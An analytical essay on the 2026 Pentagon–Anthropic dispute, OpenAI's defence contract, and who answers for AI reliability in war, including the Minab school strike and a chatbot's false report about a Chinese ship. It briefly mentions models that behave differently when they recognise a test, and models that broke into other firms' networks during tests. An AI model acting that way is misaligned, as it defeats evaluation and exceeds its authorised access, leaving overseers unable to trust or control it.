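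Amodei and his co-authors treated advice differently from autonomous action in 2016, with good reason. A person may notice a bad recommendation, while a fully autonomous weapon would act on the mistake. But a person needs time and information to check the advice. A model that is unpredictable in new situations will also be unpredictable when it summarises reports about them, and an officer who reads only the summary may never learn that it is wrong.

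Anthropic may also know little about how its model performs in such work. After an American airstrike killed schoolchildren on the first day of the war, Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the military had used Claude in it. He said he didn't know, according to The Intercept.

Accounts of Anthropic's limits conflict. In November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told the television channel CNBC that the company's terms also prohibited "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026) had reported in February that Anthropic wanted assurances about some offensive or lethal decision-making. If these accounts are right, Anthropic's limits covered more decision support than Amodei's statement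 suggests. But Michael's description is hard to reconcile with the reports that staff used Claude through Maven, and Amodei insisted that there were only two exceptions.

### The Pentagon's reply

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department didn't want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that operate without human involvement. Shah reported that Parnell still gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to allow use "for all lawful purposes". Michael called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" who wanted personal control of the armed forces.

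The more serious argument behind the insults is that an unelected company gains some control over defence policy if it can decide which lawful operations its product will support. Amodei accepted the principle, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But he also claimed a manufacturer's ordinary right to say what its product can't safely do. An aircraft maker can refuse to certify a jet above a certain speed without trying to set defence policy.

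In their published replies, officials argued about authority and didn't answer the point about reliability. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) quotes a senior official who called the problem with Amodei "ideological" and a post by President Trump declaring that "WE will decide the fate of our Country". In these public exchanges, the Pentagon didn't offer test results showing that Claude was good enough or point out that its own rules already require testing for autonomous weapons, though it may have made either argument to Anthropic in private.

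Requiring that use be "lawful" also doesn't determine how reliable a model must be. Opinio Juris argues that an "any lawful use" clause raises problems for decision support as well as for autonomous weapons, because the laws of war require armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions before an attack. A commander who trusts unreliable software may breach those duties. But the law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate, and software can be legal to use and still too inaccurate for the job. Khlaaf had made this distinction between legality and safety two years earlier.

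### The action against Anthropic

On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, then directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it. Rosen notes that the government had used this power against suppliers linked to adversaries, such as China's Huawei, but never against an American company. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of the designation on 4 March.

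The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic on one of them. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it couldn't use the dispute to cut Anthropic off from unrelated business (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

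Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

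By early December 2026 the court had apparently not announced a decision, so the designation under the procurement law still stood. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90% of the department's classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*). In November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities" and still considered Anthropic a risk.

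### OpenAI's agreement

In early February 2026, OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's general terms and agreed to offer ChatGPT for "all lawful uses" through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, wrote that this prevented OpenAI from restricting use for moral or technical reasons. If he is right, OpenAI gave up the power to stop the Pentagon from using ChatGPT for lawful tasks beyond the model's abilities.

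OpenAI reached a second agreement, for classified networks, on 27 February, the day Trump acted against Anthropic. It announced three "red lines" in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and published some of the contract. It added stronger language on surveillance on 2 March.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Refused "any lawful use" | "All lawful purposes", subject to existing law and protocols |
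| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous | No independent control of them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans |
| Other automated decisions | No separate exception | None that the same rules reserve for a person |
| Reliability | Models not reliable enough for autonomous weapons; offer of joint research | Testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems under a Pentagon directive |
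| Enforcement | Contract terms and safeguards built into Claude | Contract terms, cloud-only access, monitoring software and OpenAI staff |

OpenAI's red line rules out directing any autonomous weapons, but under the contract it promises to respect Pentagon policy, which doesn't ban all of them. OpenAI says this makes no practical difference because it supplies the model only through the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need software on board. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concluded that the wording allows any use the government considers legal.

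However, OpenAI's contract contains the clearest reliability requirement in any of these documents. It cites Directive 3000.09, which requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems in realistic conditions before deployment. This is close to what engineers mean by test and evaluation, so developers' defence agreements do not all ignore reliability.

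But the clause restates a rule the Pentagon had already made, and it doesn't require OpenAI to run a test or meet a standard. And because the directive is about weapons, a program that summarises reports for an officer would probably fall outside it, even if the officer used the summary to choose a target.

OpenAI's monitoring software checks for uses that cross the red lines. It might block a request to control a drone, but it isn't designed to detect errors in permitted uses, such as a summary that puts a school on the wrong street. OpenAI also promised not to supply models with the "guardrails off". In that promise, as in most of the public argument, "safe" means that a model refuses certain requests, not that it carries out the others accurately.

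### When a refusal counts as a failure

The Pentagon's own complaint about reliability was that the models sometimes refused requests. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court that ruled against Anthropic cited cases in which Claude had declined the government's requests, although Anthropic had later resolved them. The court also worried that Anthropic could influence the model through training or updates. In the law firm's account, the case depended on who controlled Claude, not on how often it gave wrong answers.

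The Pentagon's objection to refusals makes sense in engineering terms, because a model specified to summarise every report fails each time it refuses. A model that won't summarise an account of a bombing because it describes violence could delay an urgent warning. But reducing refusals doesn't make the summaries more accurate. Suppose a model receives 1,000 reports, refuses 50 and misreads 2% of the rest. It misreads 19 and summarises 931 correctly. If the developer removes the refusals and the error rate stays at 2%, the model summarises 980 correctly and misreads 20, so officers get 49 more correct summaries and one more false one that they might act on.

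The Pentagon at one point sought this kind of change. The Intercept obtained a contract document that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says it was an earlier draft from the Pentagon and that the company rejected the wording. The Pentagon says the phrase isn't in any active contract with OpenAI, but neither gave The Intercept the final text. The Intercept isn't a disinterested party because it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's own explanation attributes the request to the Pentagon.

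The phrase appeared under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement". The readable part of that passage describes how rarely the models should refuse, but not how often they are allowed to be wrong. Much of the document is blacked out, so an accuracy requirement may exist elsewhere.

### Did officials take safety work as proof of fitness?

The best evidence that officials trusted developers to judge danger is in more than 400 pages of Pentagon records about the July 2025 awards and later amendments, which The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The contracts called for the companies to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon. The stated reason was that frontier developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft". Khlaaf told The Intercept this was "a very concerning development". She questioned whether companies whose models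 had just broken into other firms' networks during tests were fit to help design guardrails. She said their forecasts so far had little evidence behind them and tended to stress risks that suited the companies, such as an AI arms race and "speculative 'existential' risks".

Those passages show that the Pentagon respected developers' expertise about future dangers, but not that it accepted a safety framework in place of a test. The contracts also allowed the Pentagon to share data for benchmarks based on its own uses. With that data, a developer could measure how often its model misread military material, which public leaderboards can't show. The published pages don't show whether anyone did this.

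Other evidence suggests that officials knew about the weaknesses and wanted the models anyway. In November 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, said that most available systems weren't "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. The January 2026 memorandum, which Rosen quotes, directed the department to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment". A month later, Amodei publicly told the Pentagon that his product was too unreliable for one kind of weapon, and the Pentagon still insisted on a contract without that exception. These officials may be taking too much risk, but a developer's vocabulary hasn't misled them.

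Khlaaf's own account of the 2025 awards partly supports this explanation. She told DefenseScoop that testing and evaluation usually take much longer than the awards allowed, and that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing. If haste and staff cuts explain the missing tests, developers' use of the word "safety" matters less. It could still have made the haste easier to defend, and the CDAO's praise for the companies' work on risk is consistent with that. There seems to be no survey on whether the public takes a company's safety work as evidence that its models are fit for war.

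The dispute with Anthropic is awkward for Khlaaf's position as well as the developers'. In September 2026 she told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations make decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including recommending targets and setting the guardrails on a state's use of force. Michael would agree that companies shouldn't set the guardrails, but he and Khlaaf want very different alternatives. Khlaaf wants independent assessment, which would give the state a reason to trust or reject a model. Until someone does that assessment, a supplier's refusal may be the only thing that keeps an unreliable model out of a weapon.

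No developer appears to have answered Khlaaf and West's 2025 paper directly. Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't comment on the contracts when The Intercept asked in 2026. OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, said its tools support "legitimate national security work" and refuse uses that cross its red lines, which he listed. He didn't say how accurate the models must be in the military work OpenAI allows.

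## Who answers for reliability when a general-purpose model is used in war?

Developers have a good reason for not saying how accurate their models must be in war, because no model has a single error rate there. The same model might misread one typed report in 500 and one garbled radio intercept in 20, and the harm from a mistake depends on who reads the result and what they do next. The developer usually can't know these things, but the integrator, which builds the model into a working system, and the armed force that uses the system can. The developer can therefore argue that its job is to supply a good component, and that the integrator and the armed force must establish whether the whole system is safe enough to use.

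This argument is hard for the developers' critics to reject because it follows from their own account of safety engineering. Khlaaf and West describe AI as "a decision support or automation function" rather than a weapon, and they complain that people discuss its safety without specifying what it is for. A developer could reply that the customer should specify the use. The argument is stronger because much of the work is classified, so a developer may never learn how the customer used its model.

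But handing over a duty protects people only if whoever takes it on can carry it out. The integrator needs facts about the model that only the developer has, and the armed force needs testers, time and the authority to say no.

### How the car industry divides the work

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers parts that a supplier designs before it knows which car they will go into. Such a part is called a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the car, designs the part to be safe if they hold, and provides the assumptions with the part.

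Suppose a chipmaker designs a controller for electric power steering. It assumes a faulty motor must not pull the wheel for longer than 20 milliseconds. The chip detects its own faults within 10 milliseconds, so the chipmaker also assumes a circuit elsewhere in the car will cut the motor's power within another 10. The carmaker has to check each assumption in the actual car. If its circuit takes 40 milliseconds, it must change the circuit, choose another chip or show that the longer delay is harmless. The car could be dangerous even if the chip is flawless, but the carmaker can use the chipmaker's list of assumptions to see where to look.

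Model developers publish some of the same kinds of information in a much looser form:

| What the chip supplier provides | Closest equivalent from a model developer | What the integrator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The function that the chip performs | A description of what the model can do | A bounded task to test |
| Assumptions about the rest of the car | Usage policies, including rules on human review | The conditions under which the model is accurate |
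| How the chip can fail, and how often | Benchmark scores and known weaknesses in a system card | Error rates on the customer's own material |
| The effects of a design change | A new version name and system card | Knowledge of which earlier test results still hold |

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a proper equivalent. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on them documentation explaining what the models can and can't do and what tasks they are intended for. The Act doesn't require an error rate for each task, and it exempts purely military systems. But a developer with European customers has to write the documentation anyway and could give an army a copy.

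No frontier developer appears to publish anything as definite as the chipmaker's list. The main obstacle is that a chatbot may receive any question in any language, while a steering chip always reads the same few sensors. A developer could still write such a list for one narrow task. The list could state that a named version left out an important date in 12 of 5,000 English summaries, that nobody has tested it on Persian, and that the customer must check every location against recent imagery. Amodei's public statement that frontier models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons is an assumption of this kind, but it rules out only one use and gives no figures for others.

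Foreign buyers may know even less. War on the Rocks (2026) notes that British evaluators' access to American models depends on trust and goodwill, both of which are scarce. Britain could therefore accept full responsibility for a military system without being able to examine its most important part, the model.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon accepts in principle that testing weapons is its own job. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it rewrote in January 2023, sets four requirements that matter here:

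- Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't mean that a person must approve every shot.
- Programmes must verify and validate hardware and software rigorously, then test the system in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- After initial operational testing, programmes must test any further changes to make sure they haven't weakened critical safety features.
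- Senior officials must review most fully autonomous weapons before formal development and again before forces receive them.

Under the directive, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that find possible targets, point them out to the operator or rank them, so the directive does cover some decision support when it is part of a weapon.

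The directive doesn't cover software that is separate from any weapon, so it can require realistic testing of a missile's guidance without requiring any for the planning platform that ranked its target. An engineer following MIL-STD-882E would not make this distinction, because that standard classifies software by its influence on the outcome. A Pentagon manual on operational testing, issued in December 2024, covers AI-enabled systems more generally.

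That manual came from the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge new systems independently of the officials who want to buy them. In May 2025, about two months before the Pentagon awarded its contracts to four frontier developers, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. He said it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services run most trials themselves, so testing continued, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes and gives Congress a second opinion on the results. It still has those legal duties, and with about half the staff, it will give each programme less scrutiny unless it covers fewer of them.

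### How many trials would proof take?

Even a fully staffed office would find it hard to prove that a model rarely fails. If the true probability of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than $p$, a tester needs enough clean trials to push that chance down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

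A single failure raises the number by more than half. The last column assumes that a unit can run 100 trials a day and check every answer.

| Claim to prove | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Days of testing with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer than 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 | 3 |
| Rarer than 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 30 |
| Rarer than 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 300 |

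Even a one-in-1,000 error rate can make a wrongful strike likely in a modern air campaign, because there are so many targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). If each of 1,000 targets independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being a civilian building, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be 63%. At one in 10,000, it would still be almost 10%.

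The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose 3,000 test reports cover 30 towns, with 100 reports for each, and the model's errors come from confusing towns with similar names. The model will tend to get all 100 reports about a town right or all 100 wrong. In the extreme case, the army has effectively run 30 trials, not 3,000, and can claim only that the model fails for fewer than about one town in ten. Such clusters are common in war, where hundreds of reports may depend on one informant, one satellite pass or one mistaken database entry.

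Trials must also resemble real use, as an American targeting experiment showed. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, an Air Force intelligence official, described target-recognition software that had first worked with images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it images of several missiles, taken by another sensor from almost directly above. According to Defense One, Simpson said the software was confident it was right 90% of the time, but its real accuracy was perhaps 25%. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Even thousands of successful trials at the first angle would have been very little evidence that the software would work at the second.

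Weather can have a similar effect. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the Pentagon's Maven system, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Both examples concern image recognition, but language models have the same statistical problem. An enemy makes the problem worse by changing camouflage, radio habits and locations to defeat methods that worked before. CNAS raised a further danger in its report on misalignment: a model that recognises when it is being tested could behave differently in the field, even if the test reproduced field conditions perfectly.

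Testers also have to know the right answer for each trial. A hospital can often find out later whether a patient had cancer, but an army may never learn what was inside a building behind enemy lines. If the army tests a model only on the cases it could confirm, it will probably leave out the confusing ones.

Updates limit the time available for this testing. A new version of a model may be better on average but worse at a particular task, so the count starts again unless somebody can show that the change doesn't affect that task. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for deploying the latest models within 30 days of public release. At 100 trials a day, a unit could just finish proving the one-in-1,000 claim in that time. Proving one in 10,000 would take most of a year, and the developer would probably have released another version by then. The army could keep the old version if the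 developer still supported it, but it would have to go without the improvements.

Engineers usually avoid such large tests by combining safeguards. If a model and a human reviewer each miss one dangerous error in 100, and their misses are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. Testing each separately takes about 300 trials without a miss, instead of 30,000 for the two together. This saving depends on the misses being independent, and a reviewer who relies on the same outdated file as the model will tend to miss the same errors.

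### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The number of deaths is still uncertain. According to Military Times, UN and Iranian officials initially reported at least 168, including over 100 children under 12. A later UN fact-finding mission reported 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside the compound, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall had separated them by 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website.

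According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States was directly responsible, which the US government denies. In September, The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported that the American military still hadn't officially acknowledged responsibility. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

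The public knows about that inquiry only through officials who spoke anonymously to journalists. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* retells Bloomberg's account of the inquiry's findings. The military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the database planners used for targeting. When diplomacy collapsed shortly before the war, staff had only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets.

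Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody on that team reviewed the site. Military doctrine includes a further, optional check, called target vetting, on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that it is unclear whether anyone did this check for the school.

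AI's role in the strike is disputed. Central Command was using Palantir's Maven to process intelligence and prioritise targets, and Claude, which was part of Maven, helped rank them. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site. Former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame for giving Maven outdated data. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. No published account identifies a specific error by Claude or establishes that software chose to attack the school without human approval.

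Maven may have worked as specified. If a record describes a building as an enemy naval facility beside an enemy naval base, it is sensible for a program to give it high priority. The question is whether anyone had required Maven to detect that the record was out of date. Bloomberg's sources said some military staff expected it to find such inconsistencies. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

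A carmaker would recognise this as a disagreement about assumptions. Palantir in effect assumes that somebody else keeps the records current, while some users apparently assumed that Maven would check them. The public doesn't know whether the two sides had written these assumptions down before the war. Palantir has since developed tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, according to The New Indian Express. That suggests it sees value in such a check, though it doesn't show that the company had promised one.

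The human reviews were not independent either. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reportedly considered the target, and their confidence in its military classification stayed high. Another reviewer with the same file would have helped little, but someone who looked up the address on a public map before seeing the file might have found the school.

On this evidence, the clearest failures belong to the armed force, which owned the database, set the pace and had cut the team that might have objected. Minab offers little support for blaming the developer of a language model, but it also weakens the developers' argument that the customer will take care of safety.

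### The Chinese ship

The evidence in a second case implicates a chatbot more directly but comes from fewer sources. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated during the war in the spring, which claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four anonymous sources said that American forces moved to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Officials then looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation.

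They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

No official has publicly confirmed any of this. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, responded to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

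If the account is accurate, the analyst became the integrator without anyone planning it. The analyst put intelligence into a general-purpose tool, which required no new system or test, and got back a guess that looked like a finished product. The second use of AI made the problem worse, because readers had no obvious reason to treat the report differently from one written by an expert. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* observes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work accountable for it. By that rule, the analyst should answer for the mistake.

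A source told CNN that similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, which makes it harder to blame one analyst alone. Officials said that analysts were under pressure to produce reports faster. Sources also said there was no single set of guidelines for using these tools, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. An organisation that gives people a tool, hurries them and sets no standard for checking the tool's answers shares the responsibility for what they send out.

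More experienced analysts caught the error by going back to the underlying information, a check the officers at Minab apparently lacked. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses so that manufacturers and airlines can learn from them. This near miss became public months later through anonymous sources, and there is no sign that the chatbot's unidentified developer received the details it would need to look for the cause.

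### Accrediting a model one use at a time

A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the American government, has proposed a way to prevent such improvised uses. The official's article in The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, argues that the Pentagon should accredit models for specific uses rather than declare them generally safe for government. Testers would measure a model's accuracy under the conditions of each mission. A general-purpose model might organise the workflow, but the tasks would be carried out by specialised tools that had passed tests for those tasks. Developers and the Pentagon would design the tests together, because neither has all the necessary knowledge.

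This proposal would bring AI closer to the car industry's division of duties. To accredit a model to summarise shipping manifests, somebody would have to say which languages and formats it covers, how often it may be wrong and who checks the result. To accredit Maven to rank targets, Palantir and Central Command would have to decide who makes sure the records are current. It would also close part of the gap left by Directive 3000.09, because the test would depend on how people use the software, not on whether it counts as a weapon.

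The former official goes too far in claiming that high-quality AI is the safest AI. A model can summarise a false record perfectly, and Maven may not have malfunctioned at Minab. Accreditation would have to cover the records and the people as well as the model. Testers could also overlook a hazard that nobody has listed, a weakness of certification in every industry.

A more practical objection is the amount of testing required. If an army has 50 uses for a model and wants to show that each fails less than once in 1,000 times, it needs about 150,000 trials without a failure, and it would have to repeat many of them after an update. It could reduce the testing by basing the amount for each use on the harm a failure could cause, as MIL-STD-882E does. A tool that drafts leave requests needs hardly any testing, while one that identifies nuclear cargo needs a great deal, as well as a check by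 someone who hasn't seen its answer.

The Pentagon would also have to stop people from using a model for tasks it hadn't been approved for. Its January strategy calls for giving advanced AI directly to three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level. A chatbot that answers questions about leave requests will usually answer questions about a ship's manifest too, so accreditation needs either software that blocks unapproved tasks or commanders who refuse to act on their results.
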